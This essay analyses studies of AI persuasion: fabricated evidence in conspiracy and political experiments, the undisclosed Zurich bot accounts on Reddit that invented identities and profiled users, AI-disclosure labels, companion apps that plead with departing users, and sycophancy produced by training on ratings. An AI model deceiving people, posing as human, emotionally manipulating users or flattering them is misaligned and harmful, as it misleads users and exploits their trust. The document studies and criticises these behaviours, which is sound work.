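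Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much volume mattered by holding the AI to a debater's length and speed. Normally the AI wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly, while a debater wrote about 54 in a minute and a half. Under these limits, the number of claims it made fell to about 12 per conversation, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Listeners also found its arguments weaker and said they had learned less.

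This shows that the number of claims matters, but not why. Each new claim may add a little to the case, as it would for a perfectly rational listener. More claims are also more likely to include one that answers a particular person's doubt. Or people may take a long list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims on it. Persuasion that works in either of the first two ways can respect the listener's judgment, but in the third the listener has stopped judging the claims. The researchers say their data cannot distinguish between the three explanations.

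Psychologists have found that opinions people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner. If the AI's speed had simply overwhelmed people, its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Both had lost most of their effect, but the AI had kept at least as large a share, which counts against the idea that its speed overwhelmed people.

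### Do listeners still judge the reasons?

A defender of factual persuasion can say that none of this bypasses the listener's judgment, since Tom reads the claims, compares them with what he knows and remains free to reject them. The evidence partly supports this reply. Facts persuade people better than stories or moral appeals, and a model that must argue for a falsehood using only accurate claims is much less persuasive than one that may invent them. After a second conversation rebutted the false claims, people who had come to believe a conspiracy theory believed it less than they had at the start.

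But to judge an argument, Tom has to see whether a claim would support the conclusion if it were true, and also decide whether it is true. He can do the first without looking anything up, and he is probably rather good at it. For the second he needs a source, some time and a reason to be suspicious.

The accuracy data suggest that people adjust their beliefs to the claims they hear but mostly cannot tell whether those claims are true. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 is no match and 1 is a perfect match). Inaccurate claims left people feeling just as well informed as accurate ones and were about equally persuasive. One participant in Costello's experiments began almost undecided, at 49, about whether the government controls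 behaviour with chemicals sprayed from aircraft. The rating rose to 99 after GPT-4o argued for the theory with fabricated evidence, then fell to 10 after the correction. Each change was reasonable if the claims were true, but someone who moves that far twice in one sitting is relying almost completely on the speaker's honesty.

Relying on a speaker can be rational. People get most of what they know from doctors, teachers and newspapers. This is safer when the speaker has something to lose by misleading them, or when others would notice. In a private conversation with a chatbot, nobody else is there to notice, and it is doubtful that the program has anything to lose. So the reply is only partly right. Listeners do judge the reasons they receive, but whether that judgment protects them depends on what someone else did before the conversation began.

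### The five questions

Nearly all the reasons the 2024 conspiracy chatbot gave people were sound. The models that argued for conspiracies did not meet that standard, and almost a third of the claims made in the most persuasive political setting were unsound. If Tom's campaign knew about the second town, its selection of claims could be unsound even if every claim was sound.

*Disclosure.* The political chatbots' influence holds up under disclosure better than one might expect. Lin's participants knew, according to Nature Asia, that the AI would try to persuade them, and their views still shifted. Labelling a message as AI-generated does not seem to weaken it either. These disclosures cover who is speaking and what they want, but not how the message was chosen. A harder test would be to tell Tom, "We chose this sentence from twelve because it was the likeliest to change your mind." He might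 not mind, since he expects as much from any campaign, or he might ask to see the other eleven. The correction in the conspiracy study was close to a real test of disclosure. The chatbot's influence collapsed after people learned that it had misled them and read a rebuttal of its false claims.

*Pressure and weakness.* A list of facts puts little pressure on anyone, and participants in the political experiments could leave after the second exchange. Whether it exploits a weakness depends on whether being unable to check 37 claims counts as one. Susser and colleagues would probably say it does, since they include weaknesses that nearly everyone shares, but then any expert who talks quickly exploits it too. It seems fairer to say that a persuader exploits the weakness when it makes claims it would not expect to survive checking. The charity experiment is less clear. Claude's instructions were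 to give facts, yet donors rated it higher than the canvassers for making them expect regret and for leading them from small commitments to larger ones. They may only have been reporting that they felt persuaded. If the ratings are accurate, though, Claude put pressure on donors in a conversation that was supposed to be about information.

Someone who believes a conspiracy theory presumably wants to believe what is true, so a chatbot that corrects him with good evidence serves an aim he already has. In the political studies, researchers assigned the positions that the models argued for. Outside the laboratory, whoever paid for the chatbot would choose them. That isn't objectionable in itself, since Tom may end up with a better opinion about his street. It becomes objectionable if the campaign would be just as satisfied to give him a worse opinion that suited its purposes.

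The researchers took care to correct the falsehoods their own models had produced. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in the 2026 persuasion experiments, withholds most of the transcripts from outsiders, partly because they could help someone train a more persuasive model. Costello's team asked four leading models to promote conspiracy theories and told them they could invent evidence. Three usually complied, and between 41% and 89% of the claims they then made were false. For GPT-5.2 the figure was under 4%, so its makers evidently found a way to prevent this. Even a plain instruction to be accurate removed most of a lying persuader's advantage and barely weakened an honest one, so companies have little excuse for omitting it.

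## Undisclosed bots on a debate forum

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who, unlike the participants in those experiments, had not signed up for a study. They ran AI accounts on Change My View, the Reddit debate forum, without telling its members, its moderators or Reddit. The forum had nearly four million members and a rule against AI-generated comments. Members award a "delta" to someone who changes their mind, so the researchers could count their successes.

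### How the accounts worked

The researchers have stayed anonymous, but *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short draft they wrote before the experiment had ended, describes the procedure:

1. A model with web access discarded posts that required knowledge of events after December 2023.
2. Software randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, models saw only the post. In the personalised one, they also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earlier earned deltas wrote the replies.
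3. The models drafted 16 replies, and another model chose between them in a knockout tournament.
4. An account posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes but sometimes after as long as three hours.

A researcher checked every comment for harmful content. The researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to the instructions reproduced in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

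The team later disclosed 34 accounts, and Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*, report that Reddit had removed 21 of them. Counts of the comments range from 1,532, in an archive the moderators released, to 1,783, in The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. According to the draft, no user said they suspected that AI had written the comments.

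### Invented lives

Many of the accounts claimed a personal history. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a man who was a victim of statutory rape at 15. Another, writing "as a Black man", attacked the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third said it worked at a domestic violence shelter.

For *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to code the 1,532 archived comments. It found that 43% claimed some identity in the first person and 46% referred to the identity of the person addressed. Their definition of identity covers nationalities and ordinary professions, so the 43% includes much milder claims than a history of abuse. The archive doesn't show which condition each comment came from, so outsiders can't tell whether the claimed identities were tailored to profiles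 of the people addressed.

### How often they succeeded

| Who wrote the reply | Replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Models with the post and guesses about the poster | 18% |
| Models with only the post | 17% |
| A model trained on earlier winning comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

These figures come from a draft that no journal has reviewed. They cover 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts had answered by then, because the researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, and nobody knows whether the accounts did better or worse on those. The human figure also includes replies that people wrote in a few seconds. To address this, the researchers compared the accounts with individual users who commented regularly, and the personalised replies still did better than about 99% of them. But a delta records only what someone was willing to say in public at the time, and nobody asked the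 posters a month later what they thought.

Profiling added almost nothing, much as in the larger British experiments. If the three groups were about the same size, the gap between 18% and 17% is only one or two replies.

### What people did when they found out

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after finishing the experiment. The two sides corresponded for more than a month, according to a report archived in the AI Incident Database, and on 26 April the moderators told the forum's users about the experiment. The moderators had also complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the reply. The university's ethics commission had formally warned the principal investigator, but said it had no power to block publication and that suppressing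 such important findings would be disproportionate because the risks "are minimal".

Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and announced that it would send the university and the researchers formal legal demands.

The university then told 404 Media that its ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" before the experiment began. The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and the researchers broke the rules and informed nobody until they had finished. The university promised stricter reviews and prior consultation with communities. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, it also distanced itself from the work,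 saying that the lead researcher had left before the experiment started.

The researchers first defended their work, then issued a "full and deeply felt apology" and decided not to publish. No journal version seems to have appeared since. In June 2026, Jaidka and Ahmed could still cite only the anonymous draft.

### Four complaints

The experiment involved at least four possible wrongs, though critics tended to condemn it as a whole. The researchers hid that a machine was writing, let it invent biographies, profiled some of the users, and experimented on people without their consent. Each could occur without the others, and not all of them depend on whether the arguments were bad.

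Suppose Tom, the shopkeeper, posts on the forum that his high street should stay open to cars. An account replies with a fair summary of the evidence on how closing streets to traffic affects shops. It adds that its writer has run a bookshop on a car-free street for nine years.

If the evidence is good, Tom ends up better informed whoever wrote the summary. One reader of Retraction Watch argued that the source is irrelevant because everybody on the forum uses a pseudonym. But a pseudonym only hides which person is speaking, and Tom still assumes that a person is. He may spend an hour explaining what a Saturday without passing trade would cost him, partly in the hope of changing the mind of another shopkeeper who doesn't exist. So hiding the machine wrongs him even if every argument is sound, though less seriously than if it had also misled him about the street. The forum's users as a group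 also have reason to object. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots.

The bookshop is a false premise, so if Tom gives weight to nine years of experience that nobody had, the argument he accepts isn't sound, however good the rest of the summary may be. Even when the argument would stand without it, an invented life can make people listen more sympathetically and feel awkward about disagreeing, especially when it includes a rape. It also misleads readers about whole groups. A reader who meets a Black opponent of Black Lives Matter draws conclusions about the range of opinion among Black people, but here the opponent was a program. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research says the experiment also wronged the groups its accounts impersonated. Human users tell such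 lies too, and are just as wrong to do so.

Profiling could help an honest persuader, who might learn that Tom has a shop and choose evidence about shops. Tom wrote his old posts in public, and a human opponent might glance through them. Having a program read 100 of them to guess his ethnicity is more intrusive, because he never offered that information for this purpose and might reasonably expect nobody to assemble it. He could object to the profile even if the reply based on it was true and useful. The profiles brought little benefit in this experiment, so his objection is easy to uphold.

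The complaint about consent applies even when bots make no arguments. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) shows this more clearly than the Zurich case, because it involved no arguments. Its accounts gave Reddit users awards, which are small public tokens of appreciation. Some accounts openly described themselves as bots, while other automated accounts posed as a human fan of the site. The researchers enrolled users without asking for consent because they wanted realistic conditions, and planned to explain everything in a public post afterwards. The harm was presumably tiny, but even users who knew that their award came from a bot didn't know that researchers were studying what they did next.

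Ethics committees sometimes allow researchers to study people without telling them first. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst gives four conditions. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, no other method must be able to answer the question, the knowledge must be worth the intrusion, and researchers must tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, just as researchers who want to study pupils ask the school. She thinks the bot that posed as a trauma therapist probably took the Zurich experiment out of the low-risk category, though she admits she might not have foreseen such a persona.

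### The researchers' defence

The researchers said the subject was so important that they had to study it "even if it meant disobeying the rules". Their 34 accounts could argue on the forum for months without any user raising the alarm, which is useful to know because hostile groups could flood a forum with similar accounts. The university's ethics commission agreed that the findings were valuable.

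However, much of that value depended on publication, which the researchers gave up. The moderators feared that publishing would encourage similar experiments. Others doubted the quality of the work. Dominique Sprumont, chair of a Swiss cantonal research ethics commission, told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics". That is rather harsh on a study with random assignment and a preregistered plan, but the missing posts and lack of follow-up limit what it can show.

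The draft also defends the realistic setting. Paid volunteers know that researchers are watching them, and may not change their minds as they would at home. This is the best part of the defence, but it doesn't justify as much as the researchers needed it to. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained informed consent from everyone in their 2026 experiments without telling them whether their partner was a person or an AI, so researchers can conceal the machine and still ask permission. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without involving live users. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) reported that a bot could broaden the range of arguments even when users knew it was AI. None of these methods could show whether a real forum would notice hidden accounts, but answering that question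 didn't require anyone to invent a rape.

It also didn't excuse the researchers from asking the moderators, who had helped with other studies. Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that the moderators would have declined. Another reader of Retraction Watch replied that expecting a refusal is never an acceptable reason not to ask. That seems right, since otherwise researchers would have to ask only the people they expected to agree.

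Human review is the weakest part of the defence. The researchers offered it as a safeguard, but it means that someone on the team read the story about statutory rape and approved it. No person may have chosen the words of the chatbot message asking the grieving Marta to keep paying. Here a person approved every comment, so the review makes the researchers more responsible for the invented lives.

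### Would a label have protected anyone?

The obvious remedy is to require AI accounts to disclose that they are AI. Early research on such labels gave mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when labeled as written by an AI rather than a human, and other studies in which disclosure made little difference.

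Later experiments have mostly found that labeling a message as AI-generated has no effect on its persuasiveness. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read a message about a public policy that was attributed to an AI, attributed to a human expert, or unlabeled. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to persuasion, judgments of accuracy or willingness to share the message. A label might even make a message more persuasive. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes Stanford University research suggesting that people may find an argument more credible from an AI when they would have ignored it from a human.

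Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Without any disclosure, the chatbot raised support for the policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent AI label before and during the chat, it raised support by 13.1 points. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its persuasive goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

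The label alone may have failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Even in the unlabeled group, at least 98% knew this, and almost 30% remembered seeing a label that had never been there. On Change My View, by contrast, users had good reason to think they were arguing with people. The 2025 experiment is closer to their situation because some participants believed a human expert had written the message. But it tested policy arguments, whereas many of the Zurich comments relied on personal testimony. A label would probably have ruined those comments, because an account marked as AI can't persuade anyone by writing "as a Black man".

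### Why people may be owed a label that changes nothing

A label may be worth requiring even if readers are equally persuaded with and without it, because making people resist is not its only purpose. A surgeon who operates without asking wrongs even a patient who would have agreed, because the decision was the patient's to make. Similarly, Tom may be entitled to know what he is arguing with, even if knowing doesn't change his opinion about the street.

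*Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016), a paper about using bots in experiments, bases a similar argument on respect for persons. People deceive others because they expect them to behave differently if they know the truth, so deception deliberately bypasses a decision that belongs to someone else. This argument is a problem for the Zurich researchers, who said that disclosing the AI would have made the study "unfeasible" and so could hardly claim that disclosure would have made no difference to the forum.

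Average changes in opinion also don't capture some decisions people might make, such as whether to have the conversation at all. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required everyone to exchange at least two rounds of messages, so, as they note, their experiment can't show whether a disclosure would have stopped people from starting. Tom might find a program's evidence just as convincing as a shopkeeper's, yet prefer to spend his evening arguing with a real shopkeeper.

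A duty to disclose needs limits, since nobody can list every fact about a speaker that a listener might care about. A reasonable rule is that speakers should correct a false assumption when listeners obviously rely on it to decide whether to take part or how far to trust what they hear. Under this rule, a bot on a forum for people should disclose that it is a machine. A label adds little in a chat window where nearly everyone already knows they are talking to a machine, although European law now requires chatbot providers to make sure that users know.

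By the same rule, a persuader's purpose often matters more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants didn't know the persuader's purpose, and those who learned it rated the conversation as more manipulative and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. Campaigns therefore have a reason to misstate their purpose, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit.

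The lost half of the chatbot's influence wasn't necessarily manipulative. Participants read on the card that the chatbot had orders to hide its aim, which could make anyone distrust even accurate facts, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that sentence from the rest of the card. But the people who still moved towards the policy did so after reading what the chatbot wanted and how it planned to get it, so they have much less reason to feel tricked.

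## Companion apps, flattery and manipulation without a manipulator

The Zurich researchers approved every comment their accounts posted, so they clearly chose the words. But some companion apps have chatbots that plead with users who try to leave, and it is unclear whether anyone at the company wanted them to. Chatbots of many kinds also flatter people who ask for advice, although no developer seems to have ordered it. Both behaviors look like manipulation to the user, but there may be nobody who intended it.

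### Replies to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye to the chatbot in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three collections, and more often in long ones. Most companion apps earn money from advertisements, subscriptions or paid extras, so they benefit when people stay. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas said that the companies behind these apps are tempted to use the farewell, because the user has just signalled that she is about to leave.

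To find out how often this happens, the researchers held 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion and then saying goodbye. Two of the researchers read each reply to the goodbye and decided whether it was emotionally manipulative. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies. It focuses on wellbeing, and its owner is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose besides profit.

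No person was leaving in these exchanges, although the paper's summary calls them "real farewells". The replies came from real apps, but someone who had used an app for two years might get different replies after talking with it all evening.

De Freitas and colleagues sorted the manipulative replies into six types, then tested five of them on 1,161 people, who chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. Each participant sent a goodbye, received either an ordinary farewell or one of the five tactics, and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

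| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time people stayed afterwards (seconds) | Average messages they sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 0.98 |
| Implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 42 | 0.93 |
| Presses the user to answer a question | 20% | 55 | 1.46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 | 3.60 |
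| Describes holding the user back | 13% | 63 | 1.59 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ordinary farewell | – | 16 | 0.23 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined two tactics. The most common tactic is also among the mildest. A host who says "You're off already?" at the door is usually just being polite, and not everyone would count the same words from a chatbot as manipulation.

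The paper's best-known claim, that such replies can increase engagement up to 14 times, is based on how many messages people sent after a reply hinting that they would miss something. The ratio is so large partly because people who got an ordinary farewell sent almost no messages. The most effective reply kept people for about 82 extra seconds. That could add up for someone who says goodnight to a companion every evening, but nobody has yet measured the effect of getting such replies repeatedly. The researchers also told participants when to say goodbye, so the participants had not chosen to leave.

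### Why people stayed

The researchers asked participants how they had felt just after the reply, because the tactics would be harder to object to if people had stayed out of enjoyment. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why they stayed. Curiosity explained it when the chatbot said it had "one more thing" to say. With all five tactics, anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words but not for extra time, which suggests that annoyed people wrote a quick retort and left.

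A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested only the "one more thing" reply. Among people who had chatted for 15 minutes, it raised curiosity from about 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment at about 57. It worked equally well after five minutes, so users did not need to be attached to the chatbot. People who reported more curiosity usually reported more enjoyment too, so the two measures overlap, but the reply clearly raised curiosity without raising enjoyment.

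The transcripts show another reason. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which the user answered the chatbot's manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these users repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One offered to come back after eight in the evening, although the chatbot had just described grabbing them by the arm. Others were less patient, and one told the chatbot Jessie that it was about to stop existing.

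Some of these tactics may lose a company customers. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral ending, 70 after a plea not to leave and 74 after the app described restraining the user. The "one more thing" reply scored 43, no different from the neutral ending. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), a radio-style report, De Freitas says people are not very good at detecting manipulation of this kind. In his own data, though, people did rate the "one more thing" reply as more manipulative than a neutral one when asked, but it didn't put them off the app.

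### The five questions and a plea to stay

One of the replies reads, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

A friend's need would be a good reason to stay, but the company has no grounds for thinking that its program needs anyone or suffers when a user logs off. Even someone who takes seriously the idea that machines have feelings would want evidence before accepting this claim. The "one more thing" reply is unsound for a different reason. In the experiment it was a fixed line, so GPT-4 came up with the thing only after the participant asked what it was.

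Telling users that they are talking to a chatbot changes little, because they already know. If the plea ended with "We show you more advertisements if you stay," people would probably laugh. The hook would probably fail too if the app admitted that it had nothing in particular to tell them.

The plea applies pressure, but it doesn't seem to work on strangers through guilt. More than half of those who answered it did so politely, so it may simply exploit good manners. Karpas compares companion apps with the Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy from 1996 whose digital creature died if its owner neglected it. The sociologist Sherry Turkle observed that people respond to a machine that seems to need care even when they know it understands nothing. But few people would say the Tamagotchi manipulated its owners, because caring for it was the game they had bought.

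The same defence applies to some companion apps. A user who has chosen a possessive vampire as a character may enjoy being told that he cannot leave, and the reply then gives him what he came for. If he really wants to leave because he has to be up at six, the reply serves only the company. An app can simply let people go, as Flourish does, so the makers of the others either took little care over these replies or decided to keep them.

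### The update OpenAI withdrew

Flattery is a milder and more common form of the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after releasing it because the new version was "noticeably more sycophantic". According to *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI said the update tended to validate doubts, fuel anger and reinforce negative emotions in ways nobody had intended.

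OpenAI explained that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Among other changes, it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Together, these changes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some testers had felt before the release that the model's manner was slightly off, but the formal tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, so the company went ahead.

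Raters' slight preference for flattery can produce a strong habit in a model. In the earlier example, raters preferred the more flattering of two equally sound replies only 55 times in 100. The standard method turns this preference into a difference in score, the natural logarithm of 55/45, which is about 0.2. Training then makes the higher-scoring reply more likely, while a penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by *e*^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about sevenfold, so a model that flattered half the time before training does so 88% of the time afterwards. If β is 0.05, it does so 98% of the time.

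Real training never follows the formula exactly, and a developer can add other scores that counter its effect. The begging replies may also be unintended. If an app rewarded its model for the time people spend in the chat, on the figures above a hint followed by 98 seconds of chat would score higher than a polite farewell followed by 16. The researchers do not know whether any of the five companies train their models this way.

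### Flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorse what their users have done. For questions asking for personal advice and statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, they excluded replies that took no side and calculated the share of the rest that clearly sided with the user. Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest acts on average.

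The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models' replies disagreed in 51% of cases. The Decoder gives the example of someone who hung rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply described the person's intention to clean up as commendable and the lack of bins as unfortunate.

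These figures leave out most answers to the advice questions, because the researchers counted only those that took a clear side. For the typical model, that was 885 of 3,027 replies. Reddit voters can also be wrong, and because the researchers chose only posts that voters had condemned, a model could disagree with the voters only by being kinder. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently. But the pattern appeared in models from all the companies tested, so it was not limited to the update OpenAI withdrew.

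Three experiments then tested how such advice affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling of being in the right, compared with critical replies | Willingness to repair the relationship |
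|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, labelled as human or AI advice | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

"Repair" meant apologising, doing something to improve matters or changing one's own behaviour. In the live conversations the difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Neither a friendly tone nor the label affected either outcome. People who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected.

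In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people who talked to the flattering model in the live experiment rated its answers 9% higher than people who talked to the critical model rated theirs. They also trusted its competence 8% more and its morals 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many described the flattering model as fair or objective, about as often as the other group described the critical model that way.

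However, the "non-sycophantic" model was harsher than that label suggests. In the live experiment, the researchers told it to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore come from people feeling chastened by criticism, and an adviser that only asked questions might have produced results in between. Also, no one knew who had been right in the participants' real conflicts, and a person who apologises too readily might benefit from hearing that she did nothing wrong.

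The more worrying finding is that the flattering replies mentioned the other person, and how things might look to that person, less often than the critical ones did. Suppose Marta describes the quarrel over the funeral and asks whether she was unfair to her brother. A reply that praises her for standing up for her mother's wishes may contain nothing false, but it gives her no reason to wonder why he was so upset. She may leave with her view unchanged and mistakenly believe that somebody independent has checked it.

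Flattery may be less useful for changing opinions on public questions. Frantzi and colleagues ran an experiment with 616 people in Britain on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Most of them talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group only recorded their own views. The model moved people towards whichever position the researchers had given it, and more strongly when that position was feminist. Opinions also moved in the feminist direction when it had no assigned position. Nearly all the conversations contained flattery or a systematic softening of disagreement, which was associated with how people felt about the conversation but not with how far their opinions moved.

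Nearly every conversation was sycophantic, which left few others for comparison, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. Finding none does fit one of the results from Cheng and colleagues, in which a warm tone alone did not change people's views of a quarrel. In both studies, people changed their minds because of the position the model took. Pleasantness seems to matter more for whether people like the adviser, and perhaps for whether they return.

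### Whether manipulation needs an intention

Suppose Marta tells her chatbot that she is going to bed, it replies that it needs her, and she stays another quarter of an hour. As with the yearly plan, the company may have asked for such replies, training may have rewarded them, or the model may have continued the conversation like a scene from a romantic novel. On an app like Character.ai, where users create many of the characters, the character's creator may also have played a part. De Freitas and colleagues leave open where the tactics come from and whether the designers know about them.

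Susser and colleagues, like Renzo, hold that manipulation has to be intentional. On that view, the plea is manipulation only if someone intended it, and the manipulator is then the company or the character's creator. If nobody intended it, Marta is more like someone who stays up because a song on the radio has upset her. The requirement makes some sense, because people constantly affect one another without meaning to, as when a friend looks sad at the door, and that isn't manipulation.

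But it leads to awkward results. The audit found 374 manipulative-looking replies, and on this view nobody outside the companies can tell whether any of them was manipulation. A company could also avoid the charge by using a training score to select the words. Defenders of the requirement can answer that the company may still have done wrong without manipulating anyone, as a carmaker does when it sells a car with bad brakes. That answer is reasonable but incomplete, because the plea, unlike the brakes, works through Marta's own kindness.

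Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, focuses instead on the person affected. He distinguishes *manipulative* from *manipulated* behaviour, and holds that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. Klenk says Othello's jealousy would be just as manipulated if Iago turned out to be an android. If Othello had got the same idea from a bad dream, he would have made a terrible mistake but would not have been manipulated. So if the plea wronged Marta, and she stayed because of it, she was manipulated wherever the words came from. The researcher Michal Luria uses a similarly undemanding definition when she tells Karpas that a dark pattern is any interaction that steers users in a direction that puts the company's interest first.

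This fits Marta's likely complaint, since she would care more about what happened to her than about a meeting at the company. But it is hard to say what the injustice is when nobody committed one. Klenk mentions road underpasses that kept some groups of people from reaching the beach, but someone deliberately built those underpasses low. The account works if the injustice is that Marta heard a lie from a product she pays for, in which case the explanation rests mostly on the false claim to need her, but it is circular if the injustice is simply that the plea manipulated her.

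Jessica Pepp and her co-authors have considered a looser sense of "manipulate" that doesn't require intentions, as has Sven Nyholm. Chess players similarly say that a program is threatening their queen without thinking it wishes them harm. If a training score favoured a plea because it keeps people in the chat, the plea serves the same function as a manipulator's and is there for much the same reason. The looser sense fits less well if the model merely copied the tone of a novel, because then nothing selected the plea for its effect on Marta.

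The looser sense is useful for audits because auditors can count manipulative replies without investigating what anyone intended. It can't settle who is to blame, but finding that a program is manipulative in this sense is a good reason to look for whoever is responsible for it.

Klenk's account of manipulators as careless about reasons, which came up with Ana's loan, seems to fit training scores well. He compares the manipulator to Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, who says whatever suits him without caring whether it is true. Similarly, a score based on minutes in the chat rises the longer Marta stays, whether or not she has any reason to. Thumbs-up ratings partly reflect whether an answer is true, because many users mark an answer down when they notice that it is wrong.

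However, we normally call someone careless only if they could have taken more care. A score cannot take care, so the carelessness has to belong to the people who chose the score. As with the bank's accurate costs, the account may also be too broad, since it would count even "Sleep well" as manipulative if a company kept that farewell only because it brought people back.

On Marcia Baron's view, the designers of companion apps can count as manipulators. She holds that a manipulator must be trying to get someone to do something but need not intend to manipulate, since being reckless about the means is enough. The companies behind these apps want people to stay. If they know that their chatbots might be playing on users' kindness to keep them, and go ahead without checking, they meet both conditions, even if nobody scripted the chatbot to say "I need you."

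For the farewells, this seems the best of the five positions. It still ties manipulation to intention, so sad songs and bad dreams do not count, and it gives no advantage to a company that chooses not to check its app's replies. A small company that licensed someone else's model and had no reason to expect such replies would not be reckless at first, but it would be if it kept them after receiving complaints.

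Baron's view fits flattery less well. OpenAI wanted people to like ChatGPT's answers, which is not obviously an attempt to make them do anything, such as refuse to apologise to their brothers. It may be better to call the flattering update a careless product that misled people about themselves, and to keep "manipulation" for a company that uses flattery to bring people back.

### Who has to answer for it

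Whichever account is right, most of the responsibility falls on the company that runs the app. It decides what to reward, earns the money from the extra minutes, and can find out what its chatbot tells people who are leaving. De Freitas and colleagues did this with only 200 short conversations per app, a language model to play the user and two people to read the replies. A business that depends on keeping users has good reason to check what happens when they leave, so a company that didn't know what its chatbot was saying would need to explain why.

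Others share the responsibility. Someone who writes a clingy character for users to talk to chooses its manner, but does not decide to let it hold back a person who really wants to leave. A company that supplies a model to app makers should tell them if the model tends to flatter or plead. Users reward flattery through their ratings, but someone who rates an answer highly because it cheered her up has not agreed to make the next version worse for everyone.

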